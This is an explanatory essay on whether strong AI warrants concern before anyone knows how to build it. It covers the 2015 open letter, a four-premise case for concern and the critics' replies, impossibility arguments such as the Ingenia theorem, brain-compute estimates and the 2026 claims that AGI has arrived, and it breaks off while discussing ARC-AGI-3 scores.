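# Should strong AI worry us before anyone knows how to build it?

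## What is strong AI, and what is the argument about it?

Strong AI is a hypothetical machine that can do almost every mental task a person can, such as proving a theorem, running a business or learning a new trade. Nobody has a proven method for building one, though some people now claim that the best existing systems already qualify. Some computer scientists, philosophers and physicists have argued that strong AI deserves serious attention before it exists. Their critics answer that it is too remote to plan for, that the idea comes from novels and films, or that discussing it distracts from the harm ordinary AI systems are doing today.

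### Two meanings of one term

The philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" its original meaning in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program is a mind and literally understands things, in contrast to "weak" AI, the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says he rejected strong AI on the grounds that brains cause minds and that rules for manipulating symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning. He did not deny that machines can think. In a passage in MIT Open Learning Library's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he argues that only a machine could think, namely a brain or something with equivalent causal powers, and that a program alone is never enough.

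Engineers and journalists mostly use the phrase in another way. In Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI*, "weak" or "narrow" systems are those that match or beat people only at the specific tasks their designers had in view, and "strong" or "full" AI is the broader thing some developers want to build next. This usage concerns ability and leaves consciousness aside. So does the argument about risk, because a machine that could design a weapon or outwit a bank's security staff would do the same damage whether or not it had an inner life. A reader can therefore accept everything Searle wrote about minds and still worry about strong AI in the ability sense, which is the sense the term has from here on. (Whether his thought experiment, the Chinese room, also implies a limit on ability is a further question.)

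The industry calls roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but definitions vary. On the radio programme Science Friday, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury contrasted OpenAI's definition, which she gave as the automation of tasks of economic value, with one from Google's laboratory DeepMind, which covers most human cognitive tasks. She objected that the economic version lets companies decide what counts as intelligence, and added that neither definition has anything to do with self-awareness. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) uses an older term, "high-level machine intelligence", for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A system could do most paid work and still fail at many things that people do unpaid, so a forecast based on one definition may not apply to another.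 Superintelligence, a higher standard than any of these, means a machine far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and agents

A narrow AI system is built for one kind of task, such as screening benefit claims or recognising images. In 2022 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt still described AI systems in general as architectures that each achieve a single task. That description is a poor fit for the large language models now in wide use.

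A large language model is a general-purpose model, meaning that its makers train it once and people then use it for many tasks. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds in a stretch of text and the function outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. Over an enormous body of text, this lowers the average of −log p(next word | preceding words). Court judgments, chemistry papers and computer code all contain patterns that help with this prediction, which is why one model is useful in so many fields. Developers then train it further on sample answers, on people's ratings and on problems with checkable solutions, until it responds to requests instead of continuing a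 text.

An agent is a model connected to tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message. When the model outputs a request for an action, the program performs it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times, so the system can carry out a task with many steps without a person directing each one.

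General-purpose models are broader than narrow AI, but people disagree about how close they come to strong AI, partly because their abilities are uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that surpass people on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail elementary-school problems, or answer a question perfectly in one wording and get it wrong in another. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, if intelligence is not a single quantity, then a silly error does not by itself disprove outstanding general intelligence, though a sceptic may take it as proof that the general ability is missing. Nor does a brilliant score on one kind of test establish broad ability.

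### The open letter of 2015 and Tilli's essay

The argument about strong AI reached a wide public in January 2015, when a four-day conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter. The organisers released the letter on 11 January, according to World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers, such as Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun was already publicly sceptical about dangerous AI.

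The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is so mild that such a mixed group could sign it. The letter says that AI research is progressing steadily, that an end to disease and poverty is "not unfathomable", and that researchers should work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. Its closest approach to a warning is "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do". (Researchers now call that aim alignment, which means making a system pursue what its makers or users intend.) The letter mentions neither strong AI nor extinction. Many headlines suggested otherwise, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* defended the even-handed document against this alarmist coverage.

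One of the signatories was Cecilia Tilli, whom the Oxford Martin School's *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists as academic project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. That March she published an essay in the online magazine Slate that covers most of the later debate in a page or two. Tilli (2015) began with a summary of the letter that is rather bolder than the original. She wrote that research was advancing "very quickly", where the letter had said "steadily", and she gave its foremost goal as systems that act at or above human level, a phrase that does not appear in the letter. Her essay is good evidence of how a worried researcher saw the matter in 2015, but it does not show that thousands of signatories shared her view.

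Tilli's essay begins with narrow AI, which saves time and finds patterns that people miss. Narrow systems can also fail, help malicious users, raise hard questions of legal liability and displace workers, a risk for which Tilli cited a well-known forecast of job automation. Strong AI would bring larger benefits and larger risks. She imagined it providing fully autonomous surgeons and ending entrenched poverty, but also causing mass loss of work, extreme inequality of wealth, a lopsided balance of global power and, at worst, human extinction.

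Tilli argued that attitudes to these risks differ so widely because people confuse a forecast of whether strong AI will arrive in the foreseeable future with a forecast of what it would bring if it did. They then conclude from "This is not happening any time soon" that "AGI presents no risks". She described the second forecast as one of "possible benefits", but the mistake she had in mind concerns harms just as much.

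A little probability makes the slip visible. Let A stand for the arrival of strong AI within some period and H for serious harm resulting from it in that period. Then

P(A and H) = P(A) × P(H | A),

where P(H | A) is the chance of harm given arrival. Someone who thinks strong AI is far off assigns a low value to P(A). That does lower the risk for the period in question, and Tilli's opponents are entitled to the point. It leaves P(H | A) untouched, though, and it lasts only as long as the period does: a person who gives strong AI little chance in ten years may give it a considerable chance in sixty.

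Tilli stated her own conclusion more strongly in one place than in another. At one point she appealed to "even the remote possibility" of catastrophe. Elsewhere she called strong AI an actual possibility within the next 100 years. That claim is much stronger and needs more support, though the difference between the two forecasts does not show that either is correct.

### The case in four premises

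Laid out in order, the case for concern runs as follows.

1. No known limit rules strong AI out.
2. The chance that someone builds it within a planning horizon is not negligible.
3. Its effects could be very large and very bad.
4. Preparation takes time, and people can usefully begin it now.

The conclusion is that strong AI deserves concern now, before anyone knows how to build it. Concern here means research, planning and some institutional effort, not necessarily alarm or a ban.

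Premise 1 mainly supports premise 2, since anything impossible has no chance of happening. A planning horizon is how far ahead people already prepare for the future, which is a long time for pensions or nuclear waste. Premise 3 includes existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, as well as the inequality and concentrated power on Tilli's list. Premise 4 depends on how the warning time compares with the preparation time. The warning time is the interval between the first clear sign that strong AI is close and its arrival, and the preparation time is how long it takes to develop adequate technical and legal safeguards. Waiting for the sign is safe only if the warning time is at least as long as the preparation time. Hawking used this reasoning when he answered readers' questions in 2015. In the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking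 Reddit AMA on AI*, he suggested that making AI beneficial might take decades, so work should start well before "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

Other versions of the argument start from stronger or weaker premises. Russell's version, reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, begins with the claim that AI is likely to succeed, which is stronger than premise 2 requires. He then says that unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits, and asks what people can do now to improve the odds. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a forum post, starts from the weaker premise that nobody can be confident that machines at or above human level are more than a decade away. It argues that reasonable uncertainty should therefore allow at least a 1% chance of such machines within five years, and that a danger of that size warrants urgent investigation.

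Supporters often add that AI systems already in use are changing work, the economy and government. This claim is separate from the four premises, because today's systems could be disruptive even if strong AI were impossible, and harmless even if strong AI would be dangerous. It would take a further argument to show that the claim supports the premises.

### What the critics deny

Most critics reject one premise of the argument, not the whole case. It helps to know which one, because a reply to doubts about one premise doesn't address doubts about another.

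People who think computers will never reproduce all human mental faculties deny premise 1. They can still fear the machines, because an autonomous weapon can be dangerous without all of those faculties.

Far more people deny premise 2. Shadbolt allowed that AI had made great advances but argued that general intelligence was unlikely to emerge any time soon. *Should we be afraid of AI?* goes further and calls true AI "utterly implausible". A reader's reply to *The basic argument for AI safety* disputes its 1% figure. The reply argues that the starting probability for any single decade should be far lower, that only evidence could raise it, and that progress in language models is not such evidence if those models lack abilities that general intelligence requires. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* adds that the necessary scientific breakthroughs could easily take many decades. Denying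 that strong AI will arrive by 2030 is a much weaker claim than denying that it will arrive this century. Someone who expects it in fifty years makes only the weaker claim, and so concedes premise 2 to anybody who plans that far ahead.

Some researchers dispute premise 3 because they expect people to keep control of AI without special effort. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Slate summary of the debate on AI Safety* preserves a 2016 Slate passage that gives their reasoning, which is that people will build intelligent systems and people will control them, so there is nothing to worry about. Safety researchers reply that nobody has grounds for assuming such control over a generally intelligent system. A narrower objection, in the magazine Noema, is to the scenario in which a rogue superintelligence causes extinction. It holds that this scenario depends on dubious assumptions about how intelligence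 and society evolve, and that physical constraints would stand in the machine's way. A critic can accept this objection and still expect strong AI to do grave damage short of extinction.

The dispute over premise 4 is partly one of degree. LeCun called the familiar questions about runaway AI "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When asked to clarify, he agreed that people should think about the danger and set up guidelines, as bioethics panels did before genetic engineering was common, but he insisted that there was quite a bit of time. *Slate Star Codex* concluded from such remarks that the two camps of 2015 differed mainly over when to start preparing. That may oversimplify the disagreement, since the blogger was arguing for one side. He also chose the worried researchers on his list for their strong statements of worry, so the list shows that respected people held the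 view, but not how many did.

The myth objection, that strong AI is a story and not a realistic prospect, is harder to match to a single premise. Bender (2026) traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956, describes it as a marketing term from the outset, and notes that thinking machines appeared in fiction long before. The objection bears on premise 2, and sometimes on premise 1, through claims about where the idea came from and whom it benefits. Stephen Hawking and fellow scientists (2014) had already warned, in an article prompted by a Hollywood film, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" could be a historic mistake.

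Critics who call the subject a distraction can accept all four premises and still object to the priority it receives. A commentator in GeekWire's *Guest Commentary Real Threat Artificial Intelligence* complained in 2016 that talk of an intelligence explosion diverts attention from a larger and more imminent threat, the loss of jobs. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices and by extreme promises and threats. Researchers themselves mostly worry about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on 3,718 answers to an open question about what worries researchers most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. More named the control or alignment of future systems, and many more named the ways people use AI once it leaves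 the laboratory. But the question asked only for the greatest worry, so respondents who named present misuse could still accept all four premises.

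## Does any known limit rule out human-level AI?

The first premise of the case for concern, that no known limit rules out strong AI, rests mainly on the example of the human brain. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and produces every ability that strong AI would need. If the brain is a physical system, the laws of physics permit at least one arrangement of matter with those abilities. Those laws don't restrict such arrangements to living tissue, so people could in principle deliberately build another, and the only remaining obstacles are engineering ones.

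Someone who thinks the mind is partly non-physical will reject this argument at the outset. Even for a thorough materialist, it shows only that some physical device can do what a brain does. It extends to digital computers only if the relevant brain processes are computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure can reproduce them or at least their results. For people to actually build such a machine, the right procedure must also be within practical reach. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human ones, and the process produced no description of how they work. People might therefore never find a suitable program, even if one exists.

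### How much computation is enough?

If the brain's work is computable, how powerful would a computer have to be to do it? Carlsmith (2020) addressed this question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications or similar steps on numbers in a form like scientific notation.

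He considered four methods. One estimates the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Another starts from a part of the nervous system that machines can already imitate to some degree, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy budget, and a fourth, which he considered more briefly, uses the amount of information its parts send one another.

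The modelling method suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. A rough count gives the same range. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, which is multiplied by an allowance of 1 to 100 operations per signal. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%.

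When Carlsmith wrote, Nvidia's V100 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost around $10,000. Nvidia rates its B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, using about 1,000 watts. One B200 exceeds Carlsmith's middle value, and about 45 reach the top of his main range.

They do so only in theory, however. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the arithmetic, but in practice they are often the bottleneck. He found no consensus among neuroscientists and warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. Above all, he estimated how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create.

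The energy method uses a result named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A 20-watt brain uses 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If every operation that matters erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more of those operations than that. This condition may not hold, since a computation that erases nothing escapes the limit. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive, though he thought the computing power needed to match the brain was unlikely to exceed the bounds it suggests.

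Present hardware is far from this physical minimum. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, each uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about seven million times Landauer's figure. A B200 at its rated speed uses about twenty times as much energy per operation as the brain. Physics therefore allows much more efficient machines, and the brain suggests that at least some of that improvement is achievable.

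### Gödel, embodied skill and the Chinese room

The best-known attempt to prove that the mind's work is not computable starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

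The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is equal to a human mind, because a person can see that G is true while a machine built on F cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that the brain must exploit some physical process that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for it in a future theory uniting quantum mechanics and gravity.

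The weak point of the Gödel argument is its assumption that a person can know the formal system F is consistent. F can itself prove "if F is consistent, then G", where G is F's Gödel sentence, so a person goes further than F only by knowing that F is consistent and asserting G outright. That may be reasonable for a textbook system. But nobody could check the consistency of the enormous, untidy system that would match a whole human mind, and most people's beliefs probably aren't consistent anyway.

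Even if the argument worked, it would also have little bearing on ability. People can run a business without certifying that their own reasoning is consistent, and a machine that guesses well can be very capable even if it is sometimes wrong. If Penrose is right about the physics, conventional computers can't reach human-level AI, but engineers might learn to use the same physics in some other device.

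In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus based his objection on how people acquire skills. He argued that an expert driver responds to the whole situation rather than consulting rules, and that she can do so because she has a body, needs and a lifetime's experience of a shared world. Nobody has written down most of the common sense that this experience gives her, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could.

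Dreyfus's criticism was powerful against the AI programs of his day, which consisted largely of explicit rules. It applies much less to a system that learns from examples, because nobody has to state the rules. Dreyfus recognised this and took neural networks more seriously, though he still doubted that a network without something like a human body and human needs would generalise as people do. He may have been right about that, but robots have bodies, and many mental tasks, such as proving theorems, depend little on having one. His criticism is still a reason to expect trouble with tasks that rely on physical common sense.

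Searle's Chinese room, which people also cite as an impossibility proof, concerns whether a machine can understand and sets no limit on how well it can perform. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person replies to notes in Chinese as well as a native speaker would. The person still understands none of it, and Searle concludes that a program alone is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the whole system might understand even if the person inside doesn't.

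Whoever is right, the story assumes that the replies are excellent, so it can't show that a machine's replies must be poor. A critic might add that a system without understanding will eventually reveal that lack in an unfamiliar situation. That may be true of particular systems, but it is a separate claim that tests can settle.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer will reproduce human intelligence, because a computer can run only what mathematics can model. They describe the human nervous system as a complex system, in which energy flows constantly, parts behave differently in different contexts, and the range of possible states changes over time. In their view, mathematics cannot adequately model such a system, though it works well for planets and engines, whose equations stay fixed.

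This argument conflates imitating a brain with matching its abilities. An engineer who wants a machine to diagnose illness needs it to make good diagnoses, not to predict what a given brain will do next, which may never be possible. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, and within months of their book's publication the public was chatting to ChatGPT. They can answer that fluent conversation is not mastery, but that is a disagreement about how well machines perform, and the general point about mathematics doesn't settle it.

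### The Ingenia theorem

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) have accepted that the mind may be computable but argued that human-level AI is out of practical reach. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, and that such a system is therefore astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. If they are right, the argument from the brain is of little practical use.

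The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can repeatedly draw error-free examples from a distribution D of human behaviour, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Dr Ingenia can also freely use any learning method, present or future.

Situations are strings of n binary digits, and behaviours are strings of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a given size K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

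Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, which is about 0.4% if 4 out of 1,024 behaviours are acceptable. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which A must beat guessing. It must be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. Dr Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability δ(n) that is also non-negligible.

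Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They deliberately chose such a low standard, reasoning that if even this is infeasible, the real task must be harder still.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the paper relates it to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.

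In the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, the input is a size limit k and samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program within the size limit predicts y from x every time, or no program within the limit beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, that advantage is smaller than one part in 10³⁰.

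Although the two possibilities are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for doing it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that the task is intractable depends on a conjecture, though a very safe one.

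The proof of the Ingenia theorem then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning, whatever the distribution D.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and give the samples to M.
3. Run M many times. A single run may have only a small chance δ(n) of success, but the chance that r independent runs all fail is at most (1 − δ(n))^r, which soon becomes tiny.
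4. Test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one.
5. If it beats guessing by a non-negligible margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M must find something clearly better than guessing. Otherwise, no program of the permitted size can pass the test. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

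Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system produced in the near future will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, and that it will seem humanlike only because the tests are weak. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the parts would also be a fast way to make the whole. They add that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable is claiming to have a tractable procedure for producing it. It is fair to ask company executives who promise human-level AI for such a procedure, but the case for concern requires only a non-negligible chance that it will be built.

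### Human behaviour or any data at all?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the flaw in the first step of the proof, in the phrase "whatever the distribution D". D is the distribution of human behaviour when the original paper introduces Dr Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including the strange data of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method might learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on such data. So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything that some efficient program could compute, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

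To show this, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no fast method can learn to classify ImageNet pictures, which neural networks were already doing in 2012. The proof makes no use of the difference between ImageNet and human vision, so it would not help a defender to say that human vision is far richer, although van Rooij and colleagues do count perception among the capacities that AI cannot tractably model. Guerzhoy's simpler example is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would also rule out learning to do this, though anyone can write a program that does.

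The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular case of a problem is hard because the hardest cases are. A standard example of a hard problem is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true. But a computer can do this quickly if each clause of the formula has at most two terms.

Human behaviour might be one of the easier cases to learn, because it has so much structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and most sentences follow a grammar. Learning methods can exploit such structure through their inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Convolutional networks, for instance, look for the same small features all over a picture, which helps with photographs but would be useless on random dots.

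According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij's comments on social media imply that it matters that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. This condition excludes very little, because a source of gibberish that no human would produce also meets it. Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their position. In 2026, Radboud University's announcement of a further article of theirs quoted van Rooij's warning that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". That may be good advice for psychologists, but it doesn't answer the objection about arbitrary data.

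A more promising repair would be to show that some human behaviour cannot be learned from examples. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their input so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the output. Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with this approach. People need pen and paper for such calculations, and learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Leaving the steps out can make the problem unnatural. Nobody would call a machine unintelligent for failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. Computer code for such algorithms probably also exists, and a system that finds the code in its training data need not work out the algorithm from examples.

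Children learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of experience, presumably because they are born with suitable biases. This suggests that human behaviour is quite unlike the data in Perfect-vs-Chance. It doesn't refute the theorem, since evolution had an immense amount of time to produce those biases.

Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour may be intractable to learn for some undiscovered reason, and researchers may never find the right inductive biases. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider group of arguments, which it sorts by the kind of limit they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. Even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proof, usually because the relevant cognitive science is too undeveloped or because a worst-case result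 leaves the average case open. Formal statements are still useful because they expose hidden assumptions. If van Rooij and colleagues had made their case only in words, it would have been much harder to notice that D stood for two different things.

### Power, chips, data and money

A machine can be physically possible and still cost too much. Carlsmith's main figures are for running a program as capable as a brain, but producing one may take far more computation. In Carlsmith's example, ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

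One crude way to estimate the computation needed to train a human-level AI is to count the operations a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ in its first 18 years. Ten thousand B200 chips running at full speed would take seven hours to perform that many. But this estimate assumes that the AI would learn as much from its experience as a child does, and it leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the newborn brain.

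Present methods often need far more practice than a person does. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go against itself during training, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. A program can generate as much Go training data as it needs, because the rules determine who has won. Most human work has no comparable rules for judging the result, and van Rooij and colleagues mention the shortage of good training data as one sign that their theorem fits what is happening in practice. Whether or not the theorem holds, the shortage is evidence of difficulty, but only for methods that need huge amounts of data.

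The cost of hardware to run a human-level AI depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's computation is right. On Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, hardware is no obstacle. The chips would have cost about $100,000 at the V100's 2020 price, and less than one B200 is now enough. Reaching 10²¹ operations a second, which he thought unlikely to be needed, would have taken $100 billion of V100s. It would now take about 440,000 B200s, drawing some 440 megawatts before cooling, a major industrial project that only a few companies and governments could afford. Training could cost far more in either case.

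### From "not ruled out" to "likely"

A crewed flight to another star breaks no known law of physics, but hardly anyone expects one this century. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi takes much the same view of true AI, that it is logically possible but nobody should expect it. His view is consistent, and the failure of the impossibility arguments does not refute it.

Those arguments can still lower the probability of strong AI for anyone who finds them partly convincing. If a barrier would make strong AI impossible, then

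P(A) = P(no barrier) × P(A | no barrier),

where A again stands for the arrival of strong AI within some period. Take someone who is 80% sure that one of the impossibility arguments is right, and who would otherwise give strong AI an even chance this century. That person should still give it a 10% chance. To bring the figure close to zero by this route, one has to be almost certain that a barrier exists, and with the flaws described above, none of the arguments justifies such certainty. The even chance in the example is an assumption, however, and the brain offers no support for it. Any real figure for P(A | no barrier) has to come from evidence about the methods people have and how fast they are improving.

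## Is it still true that nobody knows how to build it?

AI methods have improved so much since Tilli's essay that some people now deny its premise that strong AI does not yet exist. Whether they are right depends partly on what "knowing how to build it" means. It could mean having a method (a procedure that will produce strong AI if followed), an understanding of why the method works, or control (the ability to make the finished system do what its builders intend).

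Engineers often learn how to build a machine, why it works and how to make it safe at different times. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines, and boilers kept exploding for decades after that.

### The claim in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most careful case that human-level AI already exists. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which is close to the ability sense of strong AI. They argue that no single test can establish general intelligence, so people should judge machines as they judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour.

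Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson described in an article for the University of California San Diego. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Alan Turing's imitation game tests. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the best language models already meet the first two, and that it would be unfair to require the third when so few people reach it.

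The evidence for the lowest tier includes a March 2025 experiment in which judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person picked the model as the human 73% of the time. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and the researchers had told the model to adopt a persona.

Most of the comment's replies to objections compare machines with individual people. Language models state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories and biases. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took one. They rarely act unless someone prompts them, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would still be intelligent.

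Philosophers raised several objections in replies to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a blog post about the comment. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues change their definition. They first define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss tasks that involve the body as an anthropocentric requirement. Will Conner thought the oracle reply was far too quick, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. Conner's point matters for the argument about risk, because an oracle that waits for questions can't run a business and is less of a worry than a machine that acts.

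Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A big enough look-up table could in principle give all the right replies at a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. Like Searle's Chinese room, the example doesn't show any limit on what a machine can do. A weaker version of the objection does concern ability, because exams sample only a few tasks, and how a system produces its answers affects whether it will succeed at others. A student who can differentiate a function has probably understood something, while a program that can do it may have learned a trick that works only on exam questions.

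In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) took the point about mechanism further. He argued that people attribute intelligence to each other because they have no other explanation for human behaviour. He thinks statistical optimisation of the next word already explains what a language model does, so he sees no need to add intelligence. But the training objective doesn't fully explain what training produces, just as natural selection's optimisation for reproduction doesn't explain how people do algebra. His test would also make the verdict depend on the observer's ignorance, since a complete neuroscience would remove the reason for calling people intelligent.

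*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which has its own associations. This is fair, because most readers take the industry's term to mean a machine that can replace a person at work, and the first two tiers do not establish that.

### Brockman, Huang and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to another journalist's report cited in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had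 become a marketing term.

Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it can work largely on its own and does better than people at most work that has economic value, which is the economic definition Chowdhury criticised. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared this definition with the company's own results. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores hardly suggest that Astra already outperforms people at most paid work, though they don't translate directly into a share of the economy.

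Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, was less hesitant. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported his announcement five days after Astra's release. Huang had also said in March that AGI had been reached, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres. Huang may still be right, but because his company has a financial interest in AI, his statement adds little to the evidence from the test results.

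### What the tests measure

The most widely quoted of those results comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. Earlier in 2026 the best models scored almost zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

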